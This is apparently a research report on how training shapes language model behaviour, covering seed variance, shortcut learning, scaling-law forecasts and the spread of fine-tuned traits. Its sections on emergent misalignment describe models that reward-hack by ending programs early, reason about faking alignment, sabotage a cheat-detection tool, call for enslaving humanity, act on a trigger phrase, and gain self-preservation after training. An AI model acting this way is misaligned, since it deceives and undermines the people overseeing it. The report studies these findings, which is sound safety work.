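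Repeating the pretraining of a language model costs far more, so the evidence there comes from small models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, until they had ten models of each size, each with a different random seed. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same across seeds, except for two of the largest models whose training had loss spikes. The models agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of the answers by chance, a value of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%.

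Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed across five of those seeds. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they learned how common each word is. Then each began to use context in its own way, and they grew apart until about step 2,000, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had begun. For rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than at the start.

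Some abilities depend on the random seed in an all-or-nothing way. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which some models of a given size succeed and the others fail. If 30% of seeds succeed completely and the rest fail completely, the average score is 30%, even though no model scores 30%. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces these sudden gains in ability to the moment when a model learns an attention pattern that the task requires. Larger models are more likely to learn the pattern, but they may not learn it in every training run.

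### The coin at the end of the level

Sometimes every training run reaches the same unintended solution because it is easier to learn than the intended one. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in later use.

The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

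The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level. The result was consistent across seeds, which suggests that the training method favored going right.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it on many levels, so success rates need a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

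When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the test. Developers can correct the training data this way only if they realize that the two rules have coincided.

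In another experiment, nothing in the training data showed which behaviour was right. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape. In a third experiment, an agent earned rewards by opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although extra keys were worthless.

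More seeds would not have exposed any of these faults, and sometimes even a perfect search for the best score would not avoid them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a classifier for skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped to predict the labels, so the model with the lowest loss had to use it.

### Behavior that changes within one run

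*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single model can switch between solutions during pretraining while its loss and its scores on common benchmarks look steady.

Their clearest example is an arithmetic test with a trap. The prompt contains 32 solved problems whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new problem such as 68 − 62. Continuing the pattern gives 33, while doing the subtraction gives 6. OLMo3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, scored as follows:

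| Tokens of pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

A score of 0% means that the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on every problem. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model had forgotten how to subtract.

The researchers saw similar swings in other tests that set an easy pattern against the right answer. In one, the examples in the prompt label good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", and the model has to follow the reversed labels. Another uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In a third, the prompt gives about 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens of training onward, OLMo3-32B named Hitler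 about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Apertus, another open model family, behaved similarly.

Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

- Noise in the measurements would affect other tests too, but scores on ten common datasets stayed stable.
- Accuracy can exaggerate small changes, because an answer is either right or wrong. The swings also appeared in the probabilities themselves.
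- The weights might have been bouncing between the sides of a valley, as they do at a high learning rate. One further training step barely changed the answers, even at a learning rate of 0.01, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.
- A change in the data could not explain the swings, because every checkpoint came from the same shuffled mixture.
- The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as the compute-optimal amount, so too little training was not the cause.

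These checks rule out a simple measuring error, but they don't fully rule out an effect of the optimizer. The bad checkpoint was 20 billion tokens from its neighbors, and changes that are negligible in one step could add up over that distance. All the questions in a test also share the same trap, so a modest shift can flip them together. Suppose the right answer's raw score is 1 higher than the wrong one's on every question and then becomes 1 lower. Counting only these two answers, the right one's probability falls from 73% to 27%, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. This would help explain why the swings look extreme, though not why the balance between the two answers shifts back and forth.

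The researchers conjecture that general methods compete with shallow ones learned earlier for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. Two findings support this. Larger models followed the general method more often, although they still switched between methods on harder tests. And when the researchers continued training from one checkpoint on text chosen to favor either the pattern or the arithmetic, the model settled into the favored behavior, while a model trained on random text kept switching between the two. They call this second experiment preliminary, and it covered only the arithmetic test.

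The model's behaviour did not change on all the tests together. Even on two collections of film reviews with reversed labels, the correlation between scores across checkpoints was only 0.43. But some checkpoints did better on most of the tests, and the difference persisted after further training. After the same training on mathematics, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint also better resisted attacks that supplied the first words of a harmful answer, by 53% to 21%. The earlier checkpoint even beat the final checkpoint of pretraining, which developers would normally use.

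### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Training on one kind of request can change a model's answers to others, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. Betley and colleagues reported a more striking case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the code copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change it.

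The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would wish for or what to do when bored. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity or gave dangerous advice. It did so in about 20% of answers to eight selected questions and about 6% of answers to a broader set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o did not do this on the selected questions. The 6% figure better indicates how far the effect spread, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for their striking answers.

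The controls show that the insecure code alone was not the cause. Models did not give such answers when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them. As Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) recount in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, a model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase was misaligned only when the phrase was present.

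A common explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Shifting toward malicious writing in general makes an insecure answer to an innocent request more likely, so the gradient can push the model that way. When the user has asked for insecure code, a helpful writer would supply it too, so the shift does little to make that answer more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports evidence for this in models' internal activity. One pattern, linked to morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, became stronger after such fine-tuning, and strengthening or weakening it raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal answers.

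That repair may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. The models gave acceptable answers in the standard tests but misaligned ones when the prompt contained a cue from the coding examples. The researchers got the same result with two sources of harmless data.

The effect also varies with the starting model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares how different models answer the same 24 questions after narrow fine-tuning, and finds that they go wrong on similar but not identical sets of questions. The stage of pretraining matters too. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of one model on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

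### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Betley's team wrote their bad examples deliberately. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined whether misbehavior could spread from something a model learned through rewards. The study started with a faulty reward, but its main finding concerns tasks that the reward never scored.

The researchers further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to these tricks. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on a range of other tests worsened. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. In a simulated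 job working on the code for the same research project, it tried in 12% of attempts to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it worked as an agent. The training corrected behaviour on the kinds of prompts it contained and left behaviour on others partly unchanged, which resembles the hidden effect of insecure code.

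Changing the training prompt worked much better. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Hunter and colleagues describe the proposed explanation that a prompt asking for the bad behavior makes it less surprising, so training changes the model less. For example, if the prompt raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.9 before any update, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that answer's raw score shrinks from −0.9 to −0.1. The security-class control in Betley's experiment is consistent with this explanation.

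The rates in Anthropic's study do not apply to ordinary models, since the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where they would work. The comparison between prompts is stronger evidence. The model learned nearly the same behaviour on the scored tasks under both prompts, but its behaviour elsewhere depended on a line or so of text in the training prompt.

### How far simplicity narrows the choice

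Models trained in similar ways often behave similarly on new inputs. Their behavior there would be close to arbitrary if training could return any setting of the weights that fits the data. The experiments with random labels showed that classifiers trained on true labels mostly agree about new images. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also review evidence that networks with different seeds, and even different kinds of training data, represent their inputs in similar ways, and that this similarity increases as models grow, though how similar they appear depends on the measure.

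Different models can also share side effects of fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues trained three language models toward one trait at a time, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how 23 other traits changed. The changes in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those in the other two. Attempts to predict the changes without running the training were less accurate.

One reason for this agreement is simplicity bias, the preference for simple solutions that also helps networks generalize. It helps in the two-weight model because the solution with the smallest weights is also the intended rule, adding the inputs. In CoinRun, it probably led all the agents to learn the same wrong rule, going right, because that was easier to learn than finding the coin.

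Simplicity also depends on the network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, checking whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses always gave the same label as checking whether every parenthesis was properly matched and nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

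Most models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while two- and three-layer models could learn either, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay, which should favour simplicity, made the counting rule more common in one- and three-layer models and the nesting rule more common in two-layer models. A few one-layer models relied only on the first parenthesis of the new strings, although they could not have reached 99% on the ordinary strings that way. Li and colleagues suspect that this behaviour was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

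Wen and colleagues tried to use simplicity to identify the checkpoints that generalized well. They calculated seven measures of complexity from the activity and gradients inside OLMo3-32B. Even when they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with performance were between 0.35 and 0.56, and random numbers selected the same way gave 0.4. Some checkpoints that generalized well were simple by these measures and others were complex.

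Simplicity may explain why training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. They could confine the harm to medicine only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. For a given size of change to the weights, becoming harmful in general lowered the loss on the medical examples more than becoming harmful only about medicine.

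## What can be forecast before a training run

Developers can forecast the final loss of a large training run fairly well from small ones, and they can forecast some test scores too. Forecasting how a model will behave on things nobody trained or tested it for is much newer, and the results are patchy.

### Loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to forecast larger ones. The most common form is

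L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data. The constants and exponents have to come from measurements.

Suppose a team trains models with 4, 16 and 64 million weights, each on 20 tokens per weight, and gets losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5. The loss fell by 1.0 and then by 0.5, so each fourfold increase seems to halve the gap between the loss and E. If that continues, the next drops of 0.25, 0.125 and so on will add up to 0.5, which puts E at 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. Since 4^α = 2, the exponent is 0.5, assuming it is the same for weights and data. The forecast loss for a model with 256 million weights is 2.25. The team can't separate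 A from B using these three runs alone, because weights and data grew together. It would also need runs that change only one of them.

Real exponents are smaller. Hoffmann's team, which also produced the rule of 20 tokens per weight, estimated 0.34 for weights (α) and 0.28 for data (β). With the best split between model size and data, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the compute. Ten times the compute then removes only about 30% of that part.

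The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, described in the company's 2023 technical report. OpenAI based the prediction on models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was accurate. Companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts, though, so one success is little evidence of how large the error usually is.

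Forecasts from small models have a mixed record. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann's team found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant developers had been training large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as the length of the warm-up and the tuning of the smaller models.

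Tuning seems to matter most when forecasting from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. About 8% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations therefore gives a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

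Even with careful tuning, forecast errors grow as the forecast extends further beyond the data. If the third loss in the example had been 2.55 instead of 2.5, the forecast for 256 million weights would rise from 2.25 to 2.35, and the estimate of E from 2.0 to 2.18. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per model size. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely.

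Whether two designs are assumed to share the same E can change which one looks better. The team compared putting a transformer's normalization layers before each block with putting them after it. Putting them before was better at every size they examined. If each design had its own E, the fitted curves crossed at a size larger than any tested, but if both shared one E, the curves did not cross. The team could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

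Scaling laws also have no accepted explanation. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture. A developer who changes the data substantially has to run the small experiments again.

### Test scores

A forecast of the loss is useful to most people only if they can use it to predict what the model will be able to do. This works on many tests, because accuracy follows a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, and a team can extend that line to a larger model.

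Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate.

The 39% figure depends on the experimental setup as well as the tests. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, had an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

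The relation between loss and test scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Models pretrained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, were compared on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code.

Keeping the pretraining data fixed removes much of this trouble. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another through a shifted power law, and that the curve depends mainly on the training data. Lourie and colleagues (2026) make the stronger assumption that, with the data fixed, models with the same loss have the same abilities. This held for both of their transformer designs on several easy tests, but it can't hold for every test, because the arithmetic score of OLMo3-32B,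 described in the previous section, collapsed and recovered while its loss looked steady.

Test scores are hard to forecast from average loss, partly because the average hides changes on individual tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a neural network that forecasts test scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. Across 66 tests, it did 44% better on average than a standard formula based on average loss. Because it needs scores from earlier in training, it is better suited to extending a run than to planning one.

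Forecasts can also cover later stages, as the chess formula from Shen's team did for reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The hardest scores to forecast are those that stay near zero as models grow and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of such abilities. For example, GPT-3's smaller versions could barely do three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion weights did noticeably better.

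Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all are right. If each digit is right independently with the same probability, the score is that probability to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all ten are right |
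|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but the second column alone makes it look as if it suddenly learned arithmetic. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Many of the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

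Forecasters can therefore extrapolate the probability of the right answer, which usually changes smoothly, and then convert it to a pass rate. In *LLMs on the Line*, for example, the loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, followed a predictable curve even for a model whose accuracy never rose above chance. Meta used a two-step forecast of this kind for Llama 3 in 2024 and slightly underestimated the largest model's score on the same test.

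But Lourie and colleagues cite work showing that some abilities still appear abruptly when the score is replaced with a smoother one. This is partly because of the all-or-nothing effect of random seeds described in the previous section, which can make individual runs jump even when the average over many runs rises smoothly with size.

Both sides were right about some of the cases. Schaeffer's argument accounts for many of the original examples, and developers should be suspicious of any jump in an all-or-nothing score. For the remaining abilities, developers can at best forecast the probability that a run will succeed, which is awkward for a company that can afford only one run.

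### Scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can do many runs and use the results to forecast new ones. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on the results of fine-tuning one 7-billion-weight model with different datasets and settings. The predictor uses 14 facts about the dataset, such as its size and how repetitive it is, and 10 measurements from the first 100 steps of training, such as how quickly the loss falls. On 370 runs not used to train it, 95.1% of its forecasts of the MMLU score were within 3 percentage points of the actual score.

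The accuracy is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers carried out more than 1,300 runs in all, the new runs resembled the old ones, and each forecast required a short piece of the training it was meant to predict. They also knew in advance which test they cared about, whereas developers often don't know what to measure when the concern is unwanted behavior.

### Reading behavior from the training data

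Data that look harmless can change a model's preferences. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model that prefers, say, pandas writes text unrelated to pandas, and a second model trained on this text starts to prefer pandas too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *From Data to Behavior*, and neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data they used.

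Their own method looks at how the untuned model processes the data. The computer runs each training example through the model, records the internal numbers at the last token, and averages them over the dataset. It then asks the model test questions, such as what its favorite animal is, and adds the average to its internal numbers at every layer:

new activity = old activity + α × dataset average.

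The added numbers change no weights, but they are meant to push the model in roughly the direction that training would. The table shows how often the answers from one model with 14 billion weights named each favorite.

| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
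| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third predicted the right direction but did not predict the almost total takeover, and the fourth is completely wrong. On a model with 32 billion weights, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the observed rate was 63.4%. A rise in the forecast is therefore at best a reason to inspect a dataset more closely, and the size of the rise means little.

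Even these numbers probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. A developer making a real forecast would have to choose α before knowing how training would turn out. The choice matters a great deal, since values of about 3 or more often made the model produce nonsense. Forecasting was at least faster than training, taking about 450 seconds on one chip compared with 1,700 to 2,500.

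### How one trait affects others

Hunter and colleagues, whose study of 24 traits in three models is described in the previous section, compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning on 50 examples of a single trait. They used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the changes from the largest fall to the largest rise. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means the forecast is no better than chance.

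| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model in its prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average change when training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

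To see what these figures mean in practice, take two side effects at random and ask which will be larger. If the forecasts and the real changes both follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of ρ puts them in the right order with probability

½ + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6))/π.

This is 76% for 0.71 and 62% for 0.35, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's own figures are in line with this. Claude correctly predicted whether a trait would rise or fall 64% of the time, and the models were right about themselves 60% of the time. A developer could use the better forecast to decide which traits to test first, but it would be a poor reason to skip the tests, because it would still get about one comparison in four wrong.

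A forecast that ignores which trait the training targets, and assumes only the usual drift, reaches 0.58 (third row of the table). Some of the 0.71 in the first row may therefore reflect drift that the models have in common. Much of what happens in fine-tuning has little to do with the content of the examples. One of the models, for instance, tended to move back toward its pretrained version whatever it was learning, as if the new training were undoing some of the old.

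Some of the effects that do depend on the trait would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some individual effects may depend on the random seed.

### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues asked whether the starting model already contains the information needed to predict such effects. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and tested them in situations where two values recommend different actions. They scored each side effect as the fraction of the remaining possible change that training produced. A model that followed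 a value in 60% of cases before training and 70% after gained 10 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 0.25.

The forecast uses the base model's internal activity as it processes answers that support a value and answers that oppose it. The average difference in activity between the two sets of answers gives each value a direction. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other.

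These forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects, which by the formula above means they ordered two side effects correctly about 65% of the time. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05, so two values that sound alike to a person needn't go together in training. No method of this type could have scored above about 0.89, because a similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

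The directions also helped predict how well a model would stick to its values, although they were not built for this. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one model on 64 different sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar directions tended to stick to their values better after the researchers inserted a contrary answer as if the model had written it (correlation 0.43).

### How far a learned persona spreads

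The most regular pattern so far concerns how widely a behavior spreads once a model has learned it. For *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. The two rates fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

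where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. With a = −1 and b = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice in 50% of its answers would give unsafe advice about home repairs in 16%. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would be 31%, and at 98% it would be 50%.

Models of different families and sizes followed roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening what the model had learned. Updating just the last three layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. On medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers updated and 0.63 with the first three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

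The researchers then left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the others. The line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. One model was far off on some subjects, with a slope of 0.16 where the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

Using the line requires training the model and measuring the rate of the behavior on the first subject, so the data alone is not enough for a prediction. The line also has to come from earlier experiments on the same pair of subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues have shown that the spread of a known behavior is fairly predictable, which helps in deciding how much testing a fine-tuned model needs. Nobody could have used their line to predict that training on insecure code could make a model call for enslaving humanity, because nobody had thought to measure that behavior.

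### Grown or understood

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Their supplement to the book, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, distinguishes the code that engineers write from the AI that results. Engineers can read the code, but it only adjusts the weights. An expert on training can understand that code and still know very little about what the finished weights do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers who don't understand a system have little power to shape how it will behave.

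In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott, who writes about language models, agrees that engineers resemble gardeners, who choose the conditions but don't control the growth directly. But Trott finds that the metaphor doesn't explain what is missing from our understanding. Trott names two gaps that don't exist for a toaster oven: nobody can fully say which abilities will develop as by-products of predicting text, and nobody knows in detail how the weights produce them.

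Simon and colleagues sound much more optimistic. They believe that a scientific theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. Their evidence includes regularities like those described in this report, such as scaling laws, the edge of stability and rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones. It also includes simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly. They compare the theory to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without following every molecule. They respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by arguing that major sciences usually took that long, and that there is far more to measure in today's networks.

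The two camps hardly disagree about what is currently known. Simon's team also says that engineers found today's methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that the loss is predictable. Someone can know every step of a procedure and forecast its average result without knowing most of what it produces.

They differ over whether the ignorance will last, and whether averages are enough. The persona study is some evidence for Simon's side, since it found a simple law for behavior and not just for loss. But a gas engineer cares about an average, the pressure, while the user of an AI system may care about a single action. Suppose a theory accurately predicted that a model would give a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A billion requests a day would then produce a thousand dangerous answers, and the theory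 would not identify which requests caused them.

Simon's team concedes part of this. It compares learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its goals and personality to psychology, and says all three will probably be necessary. It hopes for major progress on its open problems within ten years, but expects an account of large language models to take considerable time. If developers build superhuman systems before that account exists, Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint would still apply to those systems, even if Simon's team is right about the theory.

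Engineers can't predict what a system will do, which is a reason for caution, but the claim that it would be lethal needs further argument about what such systems would want and be able to do.

### Inspecting the finished weights

Researchers can also examine a trained model to try to work out what it has learned, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They look for patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognizable, and for groups of components that carry out a step of the calculation. A well-known example of such a group is the induction circuit. If "Anna Smith" appeared earlier in the text and "Anna" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "Anna" and raises the probability of "Smith".

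Such findings go beyond test scores because they can suggest how a model will treat inputs that nobody has tried. They are also incomplete, and Trott notes that researchers usually can't be certain they have identified a circuit's function correctly. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative and reliant on assumptions that nobody has fully tested, for example that a model uses only a few of its features on any one input.

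Developers can't forecast a first pretraining run by inspecting the model, because there is no trained model yet, but they can inspect it before any later stage of training. Wang's and Liu's teams both did this in a crude way, basing their forecasts on the starting model's internal activity. In both studies, this worked better than reading the data or the descriptions of the values.
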